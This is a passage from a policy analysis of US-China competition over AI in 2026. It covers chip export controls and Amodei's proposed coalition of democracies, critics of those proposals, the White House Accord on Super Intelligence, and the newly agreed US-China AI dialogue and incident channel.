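| Whatever happens | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In this example, if the controls stay in place whatever China does, they bring the United States no better terms and leave China worse off. They could still be worth having if they also improved America's prospects in a race, which is much of why Anthropic supports them. But Washington could use them to win concessions only if it were willing to lift them.

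Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States should be ready to threaten throttling, presumably of China's AI development, unless China agrees to a deal that binds both sides.

Amodei's June plan also makes access to chips conditional. Democracies would form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to everyone else, so that joining becomes steadily more attractive. Any country could eventually join if it met the coalition's standards. One of these standards is rejecting AI-powered repression, which China's government might be unwilling to do even to get chips.

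Some Chinese commentary treats Amodei's proposals as a way to shut China out. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly on advanced technology and exclude China from global AI governance. Among critics elsewhere, Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules for risks this large can't be limited to one alliance, and proposes a United Nations process to work out verification.

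A lead might also provoke the country that is behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If Chinese leaders believe that American models will be up to two years ahead by 2028 and that the gap will keep growing, they have the same reason to act early as South did when it expected North to grow much stronger. Amodei replies that the alternative is worse, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

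It is unclear whether a larger lead would make China more willing to deal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By that reasoning, a bigger gap could help. But if Salib is right, China would find it harder to accept a deal that locked in the bigger gap.

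The New Indian Express uses Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that fear of a catastrophe would stop a laggard from racing, but losing its chips would not. The newspaper complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

It also questions whether the SALT comparison works. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A lead in hidden AI research would be hard to limit by treaty, and its owner would have difficulty proving that the research had stopped.

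### Who gained standing in 2026

Several groups gained influence over AI policy in 2026 without leading in AI development. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* describes a July open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support, and Amodei's September essay also used the language of pacing. The signers owned no models, but they knew the work from the inside and their employers needed them. They gained their employers' public support but no place in a negotiation.

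On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Capability alone doesn't explain who signed. Alberto thought that month that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch them, yet Meta and xAI also signed, and Nvidia is important mainly for its chips. Revenue alone doesn't explain it either, because Amazon and Microsoft earn far more than xAI and were not among the six. The phone call about Fable 5 suggests that Amazon can influence the government without the leading model.

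Lobbying may have mattered. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry promoted the idea of a race with China while companies such as Palantir and Scale won large government contracts. But revenue pays for both computing power and lobbyists, so companies with one often have the other, and six signatories are too few to separate their effects. The Hugging Face attack may also have mattered, because it gave the government a reason to want OpenAI's cooperation regardless of the company's revenue or lobbying.

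China also gained a place in talks without leading in AI. At their summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint) reports that the agreement was part of a package that included tariff cuts and a trade council. Trade may therefore explain some of the willingness to talk.

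*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US and China had established an AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The terms announced so far don't limit what either country may build.

Judged by public releases, the United States entered these talks with a lead of well under a year, much less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. The talks therefore started without a large lead, though one might still affect the terms of a binding agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

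The dialogue is between governments, so developers have to work through their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Developers would then have to supply information for the talks whether or not they were ahead.
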